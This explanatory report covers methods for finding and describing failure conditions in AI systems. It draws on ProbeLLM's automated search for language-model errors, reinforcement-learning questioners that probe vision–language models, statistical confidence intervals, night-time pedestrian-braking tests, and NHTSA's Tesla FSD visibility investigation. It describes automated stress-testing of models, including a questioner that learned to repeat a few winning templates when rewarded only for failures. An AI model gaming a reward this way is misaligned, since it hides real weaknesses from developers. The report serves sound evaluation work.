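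Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten features with three possible values each have 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values from different features appears together in at least one test. This example has 405 such pairs, but because each test covers 45 of them, 15 well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all. These tests include rare pairs that random sampling would probably miss. If two values each occur in 1% of uses, independently of each other, a test sampled at random from those uses has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both, but at least one of the 15 tests is certain to include them.

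When a test fails, any of its 45 pairs could be responsible. The tester can rule out the pairs that also appear in tests the system passed, then run a few more tests to narrow down the rest. This method works best for software that behaves the same way every time. A language model may pass a test once and fail it on the next attempt, so each combination needs several runs.

A set of tests that covers every pair of values can also miss failures that require three values at once, such as a car that misses a pedestrian only when low beams, reflective clothing and an unlit road occur together. Covering every group of three values in the example takes at least 27 tests and usually more, which is still far fewer than the 59,049 needed to test every full combination. However, the tests can only combine features that someone put on the list.

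### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Adaptive stress testing is useful when a failure develops over several steps. Engineers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, where waiting for real failures would be too dangerous. It requires a simulator and an estimate of how likely each event is.

Developers can use a search program to find failures in a simulated scene, such as a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing a road at night. At each moment, the program sets how the pedestrian moves, how much noise the camera image contains, and whether a sensor misses a frame. It gets a reward if the car hits the pedestrian and loses points for choosing unlikely events. After many runs, it finds sequences that end in a crash without relying on very unlikely coincidences.

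The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose a missed frame and a sudden step into the road each have a probability of 1 in 100, and all the events are independent. A sequence of two missed frames and a sudden step then has a probability of one in a million. A crash that needs five missed frames has a probability of one in 10 billion, so the program would rank the first sequence higher, as it is 10,000 times as likely. In practice, the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the same ranking and is easier to compute.

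Searching in a simulator finds particular crashes, so a developer still has to compare many of them to find the circumstance they share. The search also depends on how accurate the simulator is. If the simulator draws reflective strips like ordinary cloth, the search won't reveal that a real car fails to detect them.

### Using one model to find another's failures

Early versions of adaptive stress testing used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of what it has tried and spends more effort on promising branches. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, applied the same idea to language models. Their program, ProbeLLM, works as follows:

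1. It asks the target model questions from an existing benchmark until it has collected some failures to start from.
2. It chooses between a broad search for new topics and a local search around a known question, and then picks an earlier question to build on.
3. A second model writes a new question. For a broad search, this model sees one representative question from each topic so far and must choose a different topic. For a local search, it changes details such as names but keeps the topic.
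4. The second model uses web searches or runs Python code to establish the correct answer.
5. The target model answers the question, and a judge model, GPT-5.2, compares its answer with the verified one. ProbeLLM then updates its record for every question on the branch.

In step 2, ProbeLLM gives each candidate question v, which branches from an earlier question u, this score:

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

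N is the number of times the program has built on a question, and E is how many of those attempts produced a failure. The first term is the failure rate so far. The second is a bonus, scaled by β, for questions the program has seldom built on. Suppose N(u) is 24 and β is 1. A question with 10 failures in 20 attempts scores 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90, while one with a single failure in 4 attempts scores 0.25 + 0.89 = 1.14. ProbeLLM would build on the second question next, because four attempts are too few to dismiss it.

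Once the program has found a rare condition, local search raises the chance of finding it again. Huang and colleagues use the same formula as for random tests, 1 − (1 − p)^n, but p is the failure rate among close variants of a question that has already failed. If 30% of the variants fail, testing ten of them has a 97% chance of finding at least one more failure. This assumes that similar questions tend to fail together.

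ProbeLLM then groups the failures. It embeds each question together with a description of the error, so that a group reflects how the target model fails as well as the topic. A clustering program finds dense groups and sets isolated failures aside. For each group, a language model receives a few typical failures and several from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. It then describes the weakness. The correctly answered questions show where the failures stop. Without them, the language model might describe a problem with one kind of chemistry calculation as a problem with chemistry in general.

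The researchers ran 500 tests on each of 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. Error rates on the generated questions ranged from 31% to 90%. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the open model gpt-oss-20b had the lowest error rate at 37%, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast at 40%, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 44%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, averaged 59%, and Llama 3.1 8B was worst at 80%. ProbeLLM found 10 groups of failures for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 4 from the existing benchmarks, and 19 compared with 4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each test cost less than 10 cents, so 500 tests cost under $50.

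These error rates do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the search program keeps returning to conditions where it has found failures. Suppose a model fails 50% of the time in a condition that occurs in one use in 10,000, and 1% of the time elsewhere. It will fail about 1% of the time in ordinary use, but a search program that runs 60% of its tests in that condition will record an error rate of about 30%.

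The rate also depends on which model writes the questions. Huang and colleagues repeated the search with two other question writers on four models and four of the benchmarks, with these average error rates:

| Question writer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 41% | 32% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 56% | 46% | 61% |

Gemini looks 10 points better than DeepSeek with one question writer and no better with the other. Llama may have found harder questions, but as an older model, it may also have made more mistakes in its reference answers, which would lower the target's score.

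Five human annotators checked a sample of ProbeLLM's output and judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. That is good for an automatic system, but the remaining 6% matter more for strong models, which fail fewer questions. If a model fails 30% of the questions, faulty reference answers could account for up to a fifth of its apparent failures. Many real failures also don't form a pattern. In the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this, 32% to 51% of failures did not fit into any group.

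Newer models had fewer and narrower weaknesses. In a comparison of OpenAI models, the error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of groups of failures fell from 16 to 5. One of GPT-5.2's groups concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialised laboratory measurement. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so the results don't show how much ProbeLLM would find in the best models of late 2026. ProbeLLM tests questions with clear answers, so it would not have found the weakening of safeguards in long conversations.

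A program that searches for failures can become repetitive if it gets credit only for causing them. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, which studied models that answer questions about images. They used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach one model to write questions that another would get wrong. The questioner earned a reward only for valid questions that the target answered incorrectly, and lost points for invalid ones. The reward was larger if the question differed from earlier ones in meaning and opening words.

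On 1,000 ordinary photographs, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions wrong. Its error rate was 39.9% on questions from the best method without reinforcement learning and 32.2% on those from an untrained questioner. The trained questioner also covered 126 distinct skills, such as reading signs or detecting damage, compared with 109 for the best alternative. The paper's conclusion describes this difference as 16% more failures, but both numbers count the skills tested, whether or not the model failed.

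When the researchers removed both rewards for variety, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the number of skills fell to 108. The questioner had learned to repeat a few templates that worked, such as questions beginning "How many". A developer who judged the search by its failure rate would have preferred this version, although it revealed less about where the target fails.

Some weaknesses shrank much more than others in larger models. The failure rate on spotting fine differences fell from 58% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 12% in a newer one with 8 billion, while the rate on recognising signs fell only from 58% to 50%. All of these models are small, and the exact percentages are uncertain because human judges agreed with the automatic evaluator on only 75% of the failure judgements they checked. These skills are also too broad to serve as failure conditions. "Sign recognition" would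 need a further detail, such as distance or lighting, before a user could act on it.

### Complaints, logs and near misses

Real use covers far more situations than any test. If a system is used a million times a day, a condition that arises in one of every 10,000 uses would occur about 3,000 times a month. A developer can look for it in complaints, logs (automatic records of use) and near misses, where something went wrong without causing harm. For example, a driver might brake because the car has not reacted, or a programmer might notice a bad change and undo it.

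Small trials can easily miss the condition too. A trial with 10,000 uses has the same 63% chance of including it as 10,000 random tests, but only if the people in the trial behave like later users. If they are all employees who work in offices during the day, the trial may never include a dark road or a frightened patient.

After release, users report only a small share of failures. Suppose they report 1%, and the condition causes 80 failures a day among about 5,000 ordinary ones. In a month, the developer would receive about 24 reports of failures from the condition and 1,500 others. Slice discovery could help find those 24, but only if the reports include the feature those failures share. A car's log may record speed and braking but not what the pedestrian was wearing. Gaps in how a manufacturer labels crashes can also hide cases, a problem that arose in a US investigation of Tesla.

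People don't report failures they don't notice, such as a confident wrong answer, or failures they welcome, such as a chatbot wrongly assuring them that they don't need a hospital. Complaints also don't show the failure rate. Fifty reports about long conversations could mean that long conversations are risky or that many people have them, and developers can tell which only from a record of all uses. Privacy rules may limit how far developers can search that record, as they did at Anthropic in 2025.

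## How is a suspected condition tested and described precisely?

Complaints and search programs give a developer suspicions of the form "it seems to fail when...". A tester can turn one of these into a statement that other people can rely on in seven steps:

1. Reproduce the failure several times on the same version of the system.
2. Change only the suspected factor, keep everything else the same, and compare the failure rates.
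3. Find the point at which the failures start.
4. Check whether other factors strengthen or remove the effect.
5. Repeat the comparison on cases that played no part in finding the condition.
6. Estimate how often the condition occurs in real use and how much harm the failures do.
7. Record the version, the settings and the date.

Suppose customers complain that a travel company's booking assistant picks the wrong day when they write a date in figures, such as 04/05 for 4 May. The tester first tries to reproduce the error, and one attempt is not enough. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran the same scene in a driving simulator five times with the same traffic settings and got two different outcomes. A system that fails 30% of the time has about a one in six chance of passing five attempts in a row, so five successes do not disprove a complaint.

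The tester then writes 20 different booking requests and sends each one twice, once with the date in figures and once with the month spelled out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends paired comparisons like this because differences between the requests cancel out. The assistant books the wrong day for 18 of the 20 requests when the date is in figures, but for only 1 when the month is spelled out.

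### What 18 failures in 20 trials can support

The observed failure rates are 90% and 5%, but 20 trials leave a wide range of possible true rates.

| Date format | Failures | Exact 95% interval | Usual error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| In figures | 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% | 77% to 103% |
| Month spelled out | 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 25% | −5% to 15% |

The lower end of the exact interval, 68%, is the true rate at which 18 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would be equally unlikely. The usual error bar relies on an approximation that works for large samples, and here the bar includes impossible rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 questions, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval to the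 exact one, which is wider than necessary. The Wilson intervals here are 70% to 97% and 1% to 24%, so the choice between Wilson and exact intervals makes little difference.

The tester can claim that this version of the assistant books the wrong day much more often when the date is in figures, and that it probably books the wrong day in more than two thirds of such requests. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. In at most 19 of the 20 pairs, one date format led to a wrong booking and the other did not. If the format made no difference, a split as uneven as 18 to 1 would occur about once in 13,000 tests.

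The tester can't claim that figures make failure 18 times as likely, because the two intervals are also consistent with true rates of 68% and 25%, a ratio of less than 3. The test also doesn't show why the assistant fails or whether other assistants do the same.

These calculations also require 20 separate trials. If the tester had sent only four requests, five times each, and the assistant had handled all five repeats of each request the same way, there would be only four trials. Even four failures out of four are compatible with a true failure rate of 40%. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of several questions about a single passage, where a hard passage lowers all the scores. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend models that estimate each item's difficulty separately.

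A simple program can check a booked date, but testers often use another AI model to judge whether an answer is a failure. Arawjo found that statistical tests run directly on such a judge's scores produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% both inside and outside a condition, but answers inside it are longer and the judge wrongly rejects 30% of the good ones because of their length. The measured failure rate inside the condition would be about 34%, with the excess due to the judge's bias. Arawjo's remedy is to have people score some of the answers, estimate the judge's bias from those scores and correct the result. His software gives no statistics if people have scored fewer than 15 answers.

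### Where the failures start

The booking assistant may be reading the first number as the month. If so, the failures should stop when the day is above 12, because there is no thirteenth month. Testing dates on both sides of that cutoff checks both the cutoff and the explanation.

Most factors vary more gradually. Bulat and colleagues had simulated cars drive between two parked cars and narrowed the gap in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing, with three runs at each width. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

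P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

P(x) is the chance of passing without contact when the gap is x metres wide, β sets how steep the curve is, and x* is the width at which that chance is one half. For a driving program called TFv6, x* was 2.84 metres, with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.14. Using one half is a convention, and a safety warning should start at a wider gap, where failures are still rare.

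Precise boundaries can give a false impression of certainty. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 0.556 to 0.302 at 43.2% of its maximum input length, or 55,296 tokens. But the paper also gives a range for the boundary of 40% to 50%, or about 51,000 to 64,000 tokens, so "above about 50,000 tokens" would be a better description.

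Errors should usually become more common as the condition becomes stronger. *GH-ESD* (2025) applies this test to image-recognition systems and rejects a suspected condition if the error rate does not rise with it. The test helps catch a group of errors that merely happens to have a high rate, although a second factor can hide the trend.

A boundary may also depend on other conditions. SimLingo, another program in the driving tests, needed a gap of 3.38 metres between the parked cars, more than any other program. But it needed only 2.44 metres between a vending machine and street barriers, less than any other program. A warning that it cannot use gaps under 3.4 metres would therefore be wrong for some obstacles.

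Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, found a similar effect in GPT-4o mini, an older language model. He gave it meaningless text and a list of word-replacement rules, and varied the length of the text, the number of rules and the share of words to replace. The model could make 95% of replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, but with only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. Describing the condition as "more than 37 instructions" would therefore miss failures at half that number.

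### The reflective-clothing tests

Kidd and Spivey varied several factors together in their January 2025 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They tested the pedestrian braking of three small SUVs, the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. All three used forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar. Each car approached a crossing at night at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult-sized mannequin crossed from the near or far side. Without braking, the car would have hit the mannequin.

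The mannequin wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective running jacket with black trousers, or black clothing with 3-centimetre reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to 20 lux, the level the US highway authority recommends. Kidd and Spivey tested all 24 combinations of direction, clothing and lighting with low beams, and added two tests with high beams and black clothing. They ran up to three trials of each, but stopped early if a car barely slowed or almost stopped twice in a row.

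The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda hit it in 84% of 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53. The table, from IIHS, gives the average speed reduction with low beams for the Honda and the Mazda.

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
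| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped in time in every trial except one, in which the mannequin wore strips under 10 lux of lighting. High beams also helped the other two cars detect a mannequin in black on an unlit road. The Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%.

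The effect of clothing depended on the lighting. The Mazda braked harder for the reflective jacket than for black clothing on an unlit road, but less hard under 20 lux. More light greatly helped the Mazda when the mannequin wore black, but made no difference when it wore reflective strips. A test that varied only the lighting, with the mannequin in black, would not have shown this. The institute's standard dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night-time test.

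The results are stronger evidence that the two cars fail when a pedestrian wears strips than that the strips cause the failure. On an unlit road with low beams, the Honda didn't slow for plain black clothing either, so the strips could not have made its response worse. Only the lit trials show a difference between strips and plain black clothing for that car. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may process strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of a person, but they did not test this.

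The samples were also small. With about two trials per combination, each car had roughly 12 trials with the strips. Twelve failures in 12 independent trials would put the true failure rate above about 74%, but these trials weren't fully independent because they shared one mannequin, one track and one car of each model. Kidd and Spivey reported averages and ran no statistical tests. For the Mazda, the difference between no braking and substantial braking is hard to dismiss as chance, but chance may explain the smaller differences in the table.

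### Confirming the finding on new cases

The booking tester had one suspected condition to test, but a search program may test hundreds. If a developer tests 200 candidate conditions that have no effect, and counts a result as a finding when chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, about 10 will pass. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the chance of at least one false finding in m independent tests at significance level α as 1 − (1 − α)^m. For these 200 tests, if they are independent, that is 1 − 0.95^200, or more than 99.99%.

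The developer could demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5% threshold by 200, which gives 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. The booking result would still pass, but many smaller real effects would not.

Retesting on new data is often better. Suppose the developer's list also contains five real conditions, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The first round produces about 4 real findings and 10 false ones. If the developer retests all 14 on new cases at the same 5% level, on average about 3 real findings and 0.5 false ones remain. Rerunning the original cases would not remove the false findings, because the chance patterns that produced them would still be in the data.

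*Measurement Under Selection* reports an example from Claude Haiku 4.5 answering questions about long documents. Of 34 candidate properties, 20 were associated with a difference in error rate of at least 10 percentage points, but only one of these was clearly larger than the differences that random shuffling produced. Questions whose text was dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the others, but the difference was only 5 points in the held-out half of the data.

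A failed retest does not prove the condition is harmless. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 questions, the same method confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for the method to confirm it about 80% of the time.

Testing new cases can also show how far a finding extends. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a test of four newer cars with a dummy dressed in a high-visibility shirt and trousers like those road workers wear. The cars again travelled at 40 km/h with low beams on an unlit road. The testers repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy's path by more than 10 centimetres.

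At night, the 2024 Honda Accord avoided the dummy in 2 of 5 runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothing and in none of 5 when it wore workwear. With the workwear, the Chevrolet Malibu improved from 1 run to 3, and the Tesla Model 3 from 4 to 5. The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy every time. In daylight, the workwear did not make any of the cars perform worse.

The Accord result is weak evidence by itself. The car warned or braked in three of the ten night runs, all with ordinary clothing. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs by chance one time in 12. The result is more persuasive alongside the CR-V's, but five runs per outfit are too few to be conclusive.

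### Estimating exposure and severity

A controlled test cannot measure exposure, because the tester decides how many trials fall inside the condition. The travel company would have to measure it from its logs. Suppose 10% of customers write dates in figures and their travel dates fall evenly over the year. A date is ambiguous if the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 days a year. The condition would then cover about 3.6% of requests and cause between 25,000 and 36,000 wrong bookings per million. If the 10% is a guess and the real share could be from 5% to 20%, the range widens to between 12,000 and 71,000. The company would then learn more from checking its logs than from running more trials.

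Severity needs its own measure because a count of collisions does not distinguish slow impacts from fast ones. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, the Mazda hit the mannequin slightly more often than the Honda, but it slowed by 41% on average, while the Honda slowed by 22%. In AAA's tests, the Accord hit the dummy in workwear at about 40 km/h in all five runs, while the Malibu's two collisions were at 33 and 17 km/h.

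### How wide should the description be?

Stating the reflective-clothing finding as "Automatic brakes do not detect people in reflective clothing at night" would be too broad, because that is false for the Subaru and the Camry, and for the Mazda when the mannequin wore the jacket. AAA's four cars together avoided the dummy in workwear in 13 of 20 night runs and the dummy in ordinary clothing in 12 of 20. Anyone reading only those totals would conclude that clothing does not matter and would miss the Accord's five failures out of five.

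A narrow version would be: "A 2023 Mazda CX-5 at 40 km/h with low beams does not brake for an adult in black clothing with 3-centimetre reflective strips." This is accurate, but a driver might assume the car will brake at 50 km/h or for wider strips, and Honda owners would learn nothing about their own cars.

A more useful statement would be: "At night, do not rely on the pedestrian braking of a 2023 Honda CR-V or Mazda CX-5. In tests at 40 km/h with low beams, neither car slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips, even under street lighting. The tests did not cover other speeds or orange and yellow workwear." This statement reports the result only for the conditions tested. Its advice is broader, but reasonable, because both cars also hit the dummy in many trials with other clothing.

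In the booking example, a broad description hides how often the assistant fails on ambiguous dates. If it fails on 90% of ambiguous dates and 5% of others, its failure rate for all dates in figures is about 36%. "Dates in figures" is still a useful warning because customers can easily follow it, but engineers need the narrower condition to find the fault. *CB-SLICE* (2026) similarly favours small, uniform groups of errors because one large group can hide several failures that need different fixes.

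A tester can work out how broad the description should be by starting with the confirmed cases and changing one detail at a time. If the failure rate stays high, the description should include the changed cases. If it drops, the tester has found a limit of the condition. Successes matter as much as failures in this process, as they do when ProbeLLM describes a group of errors. Each revised description is a new hypothesis, so the final wording needs its own test on cases not used to develop it.

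### Keeping the description up to date

A failure rate applies to the version that someone tested. AAA recorded each car's model year, trim, identification number, mileage and tyres, but its vehicle list omits the software version. That omission matters if the maker can change a car's software remotely. *Measurement Under Selection* gives a language model's dated identifier, claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. A useful record would also include the instructions, tools, reasoning setting and hosting platform.

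These details can prevent a wrong diagnosis. The 2025 faults in serving Claude varied by platform. Users might have blamed busy hours, but InfoQ reported that Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day.

Updates can remove one failure and introduce another. Bulat and colleagues tested a simulated warehouse robot that stopped at blocked gaps in one of three types of scene. After further training, two new versions got through more of the passable gaps without contact, but neither stopped at blocked gaps any more. A developer who retested only the passable gaps would have seen only the improvement.

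After an update to the model, its instructions or the software around it, the tester should therefore rerun the cases inside the condition, the matched cases outside it and some on each side of the boundary. If the developer of the booking assistant claims to have fixed the date problem, 20 new trials without a failure would show a large improvement, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 370 trials without a failure. Until someone retests the system, the old description should stay in place with its version and date, because an update alone is not evidence that the failure is gone.

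## How do vehicle-defect investigators trace crashes to a condition?

Vehicle-defect investigators collect crash reports, look for a circumstance that several crashes share, and then require the manufacturer to hand over records that could confirm or rule out a fault. Unlike Kidd and Spivey, who could choose the lighting and the mannequin's clothes, investigators must work with the crashes that happened and whatever the cars recorded. In the United States, the Office of Defects Investigation at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, does this work.

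### The stages of an investigation

A case can go through four stages:

1. In screening, staff go through complaints from the public, manufacturers' warranty and injury data, service bulletins and earlier recalls, and decide whether to open a case.
2. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators send the manufacturer an information request, which is a letter of numbered questions, and study the reply.
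3. In an engineering analysis, they send a further letter and examine the suspected fault in technical detail.
4. NHTSA then closes the case, or the manufacturer recalls the vehicles, which means notifying owners and fixing the defect for free.

A case can also be closed or lead to a recall right after the preliminary evaluation. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), the Transportation Department's auditor, divides the same work into five stages because it splits screening into smaller steps and counts recall management separately.

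NHTSA has no minimum number of reports for opening an investigation, so a handful of crashes can be enough. Older NHTSA slides give targets of 4 months for a preliminary evaluation and 12 months for an engineering analysis, but cases can take far longer. In 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the evaluation on July 2, 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

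### The crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes the agency's earlier sources of timely crash reports as limited and inconsistent. The rules differ between automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while the driver constantly watches the road. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name.

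The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025. A manufacturer must report a Level 2 crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it and at least one of these things happened:

- Someone died.
- Someone went to hospital for treatment.
- An airbag deployed.
- A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

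In 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five (Mayer Brown, 2025) and stopped requiring routine updates when a company has nothing new to add. It also changed which crashes companies must report, which probably matters more for tracing failure conditions. A crash whose only reportable consequence is a tow now triggers a report for automated driving systems but not for Level 2 systems. If a Tesla using FSD runs off a foggy road, nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys, Tesla no longer has to report it, even if the car is towed. Investigators therefore lose some of the minor crashes that could reveal a pattern before a fatal crash.

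The deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash. Tesla reported a fatal crash on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened on November 28, 2023. The delay alone does not show that Tesla broke the rules, but it means NHTSA can wait months for a basic fact. In August 2025 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into Tesla's reporting. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes numerous reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash.

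People outside NHTSA see less than the agency does, because a company can ask it to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside the conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Anyone looking for a failure condition would want all three. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* on new federal records whose redactions limited what the public could learn about the deaths.

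### Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It also added software to detect when the cameras' view had become too poor, and NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a case covering about 2.4 million vehicles. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions with FSD engaged. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. NHTSA learned of all four through reports filed under the crash-reporting order.

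The preliminary evaluation took 17 months instead of four. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA learned of two of the nine crashes from Tesla itself and the other seven from reports under the order or in the media. The death toll was still one. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

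In 2024 NHTSA was investigating a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In 2026 the alleged defect was instead that the degradation detection system did not detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated or properly warn the driver.

This is a different fault from poor vision. Cameras and people both see less in fog, but a Level 2 system can still be reasonably safe there if the driver knows when to take over. A driver who can see the fog may not know how much of it FSD can handle, and low sun may affect a camera more than it affects someone wearing sunglasses. The narrower description also allows more remedies, since Tesla could improve the system's vision or make it detect sooner that it can't see.

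NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes investigators had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. Tesla's own analysis found that the update, if installed, might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. The analysis gives no reason to expect that the update would have helped in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

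The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

### The questions NHTSA asked

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter with 24 numbered requests. Much of it would also work for other AI systems.

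NHTSA counts a crash if the car detected reduced visibility, a later assessment found it or a consumer alleged it. Counting only crashes where the car detected the problem would have excluded the failures NHTSA wanted to study. It defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle "cannot clear" that keeps the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain may not qualify, because wipers can clear it. This definition covers the right crashes, but it depends on how the system performs, so nobody can use it to count foggy miles from weather records. To get a description that others could use, NHTSA also asked for measurements such as visibility range and fog density.

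NHTSA then asked Tesla to sort conditions by how FSD responds to them. For each design of the system since 2020, Tesla had to list:

- the conditions that may reduce its ability to detect and plan a path ahead
- those it recognises while continuing to drive
- those it recognises and responds to by handing control to the driver
- those it cannot recognise

The last group matters most for this case, because a driver can't expect a warning there. It is also the hardest to list, since Tesla can include only conditions it knows about.

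For conditions that lead to a handover, NHTSA wanted the time from when the obstruction first comes into view to when the system recognises it, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. An example with invented times shows why these intervals matter. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second. The system takes one second to recognise glare and another to alert the driver, who takes two seconds to start braking. In those four seconds the car travels 111 metres. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 55 metres, so the driver can avoid a stationary vehicle only if it was at least 166 metres away when the glare began. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car crashes before the driver starts to brake.

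NHTSA also asked how far away the system can detect an object, how far away it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed, each in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla had no such figures, it had to supply comparable test data or, failing that, explain how and why it expected performance to differ from that in clear conditions.

### Error counts and the quieter alert

Tesla has had at least two versions of the software that assesses camera visibility, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For both, NHTSA requested the threshold for raising an alarm and the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and cases where the software correctly raised no alarm. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data contained, and requested ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the software.

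A single accuracy figure would not have been enough. Suppose a test contains 10,000 video clips, of which 200 show seriously degraded vision. The detector flags 150 of those and wrongly flags 98 of the others. It classifies about 98.5% of the clips correctly, but it misses a quarter of the dangerous ones, and about 40% of its alarms are false.

Drivers dislike false alarms, and a car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually produces more misses. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in reduced visibility, and asked whether Tesla had seen more misses as a result. The investigation NHTSA closed on the day of this letter was about unexpected braking, so Tesla had reasons to reduce both kinds of error.

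In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less prominent, changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons, and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. A less prominent alert could make sense if most alerts were false, but a driver who is looking away could miss a correct one. The alert's error counts would help investigators judge between these possibilities.

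For each crash, Tesla had to give the software version, the number and type of visibility alerts during the drive, and the time between the last alert and impact. The letter mentions FSD 13.2.1, from December 2024, and 14.2.1, so a description of how FSD behaved in the fatal 2023 crash may not apply to cars now on the road.

### What Tesla told drivers

NHTSA quoted 15 public statements, 11 by Tesla and 4 by its chief executive, Elon Musk. For each one, Tesla had to say whether the statement matched what FSD was designed to do and what FSD had done in testing or use, whether it implied more automation than the car has, and whether Tesla planned to correct or clarify it.

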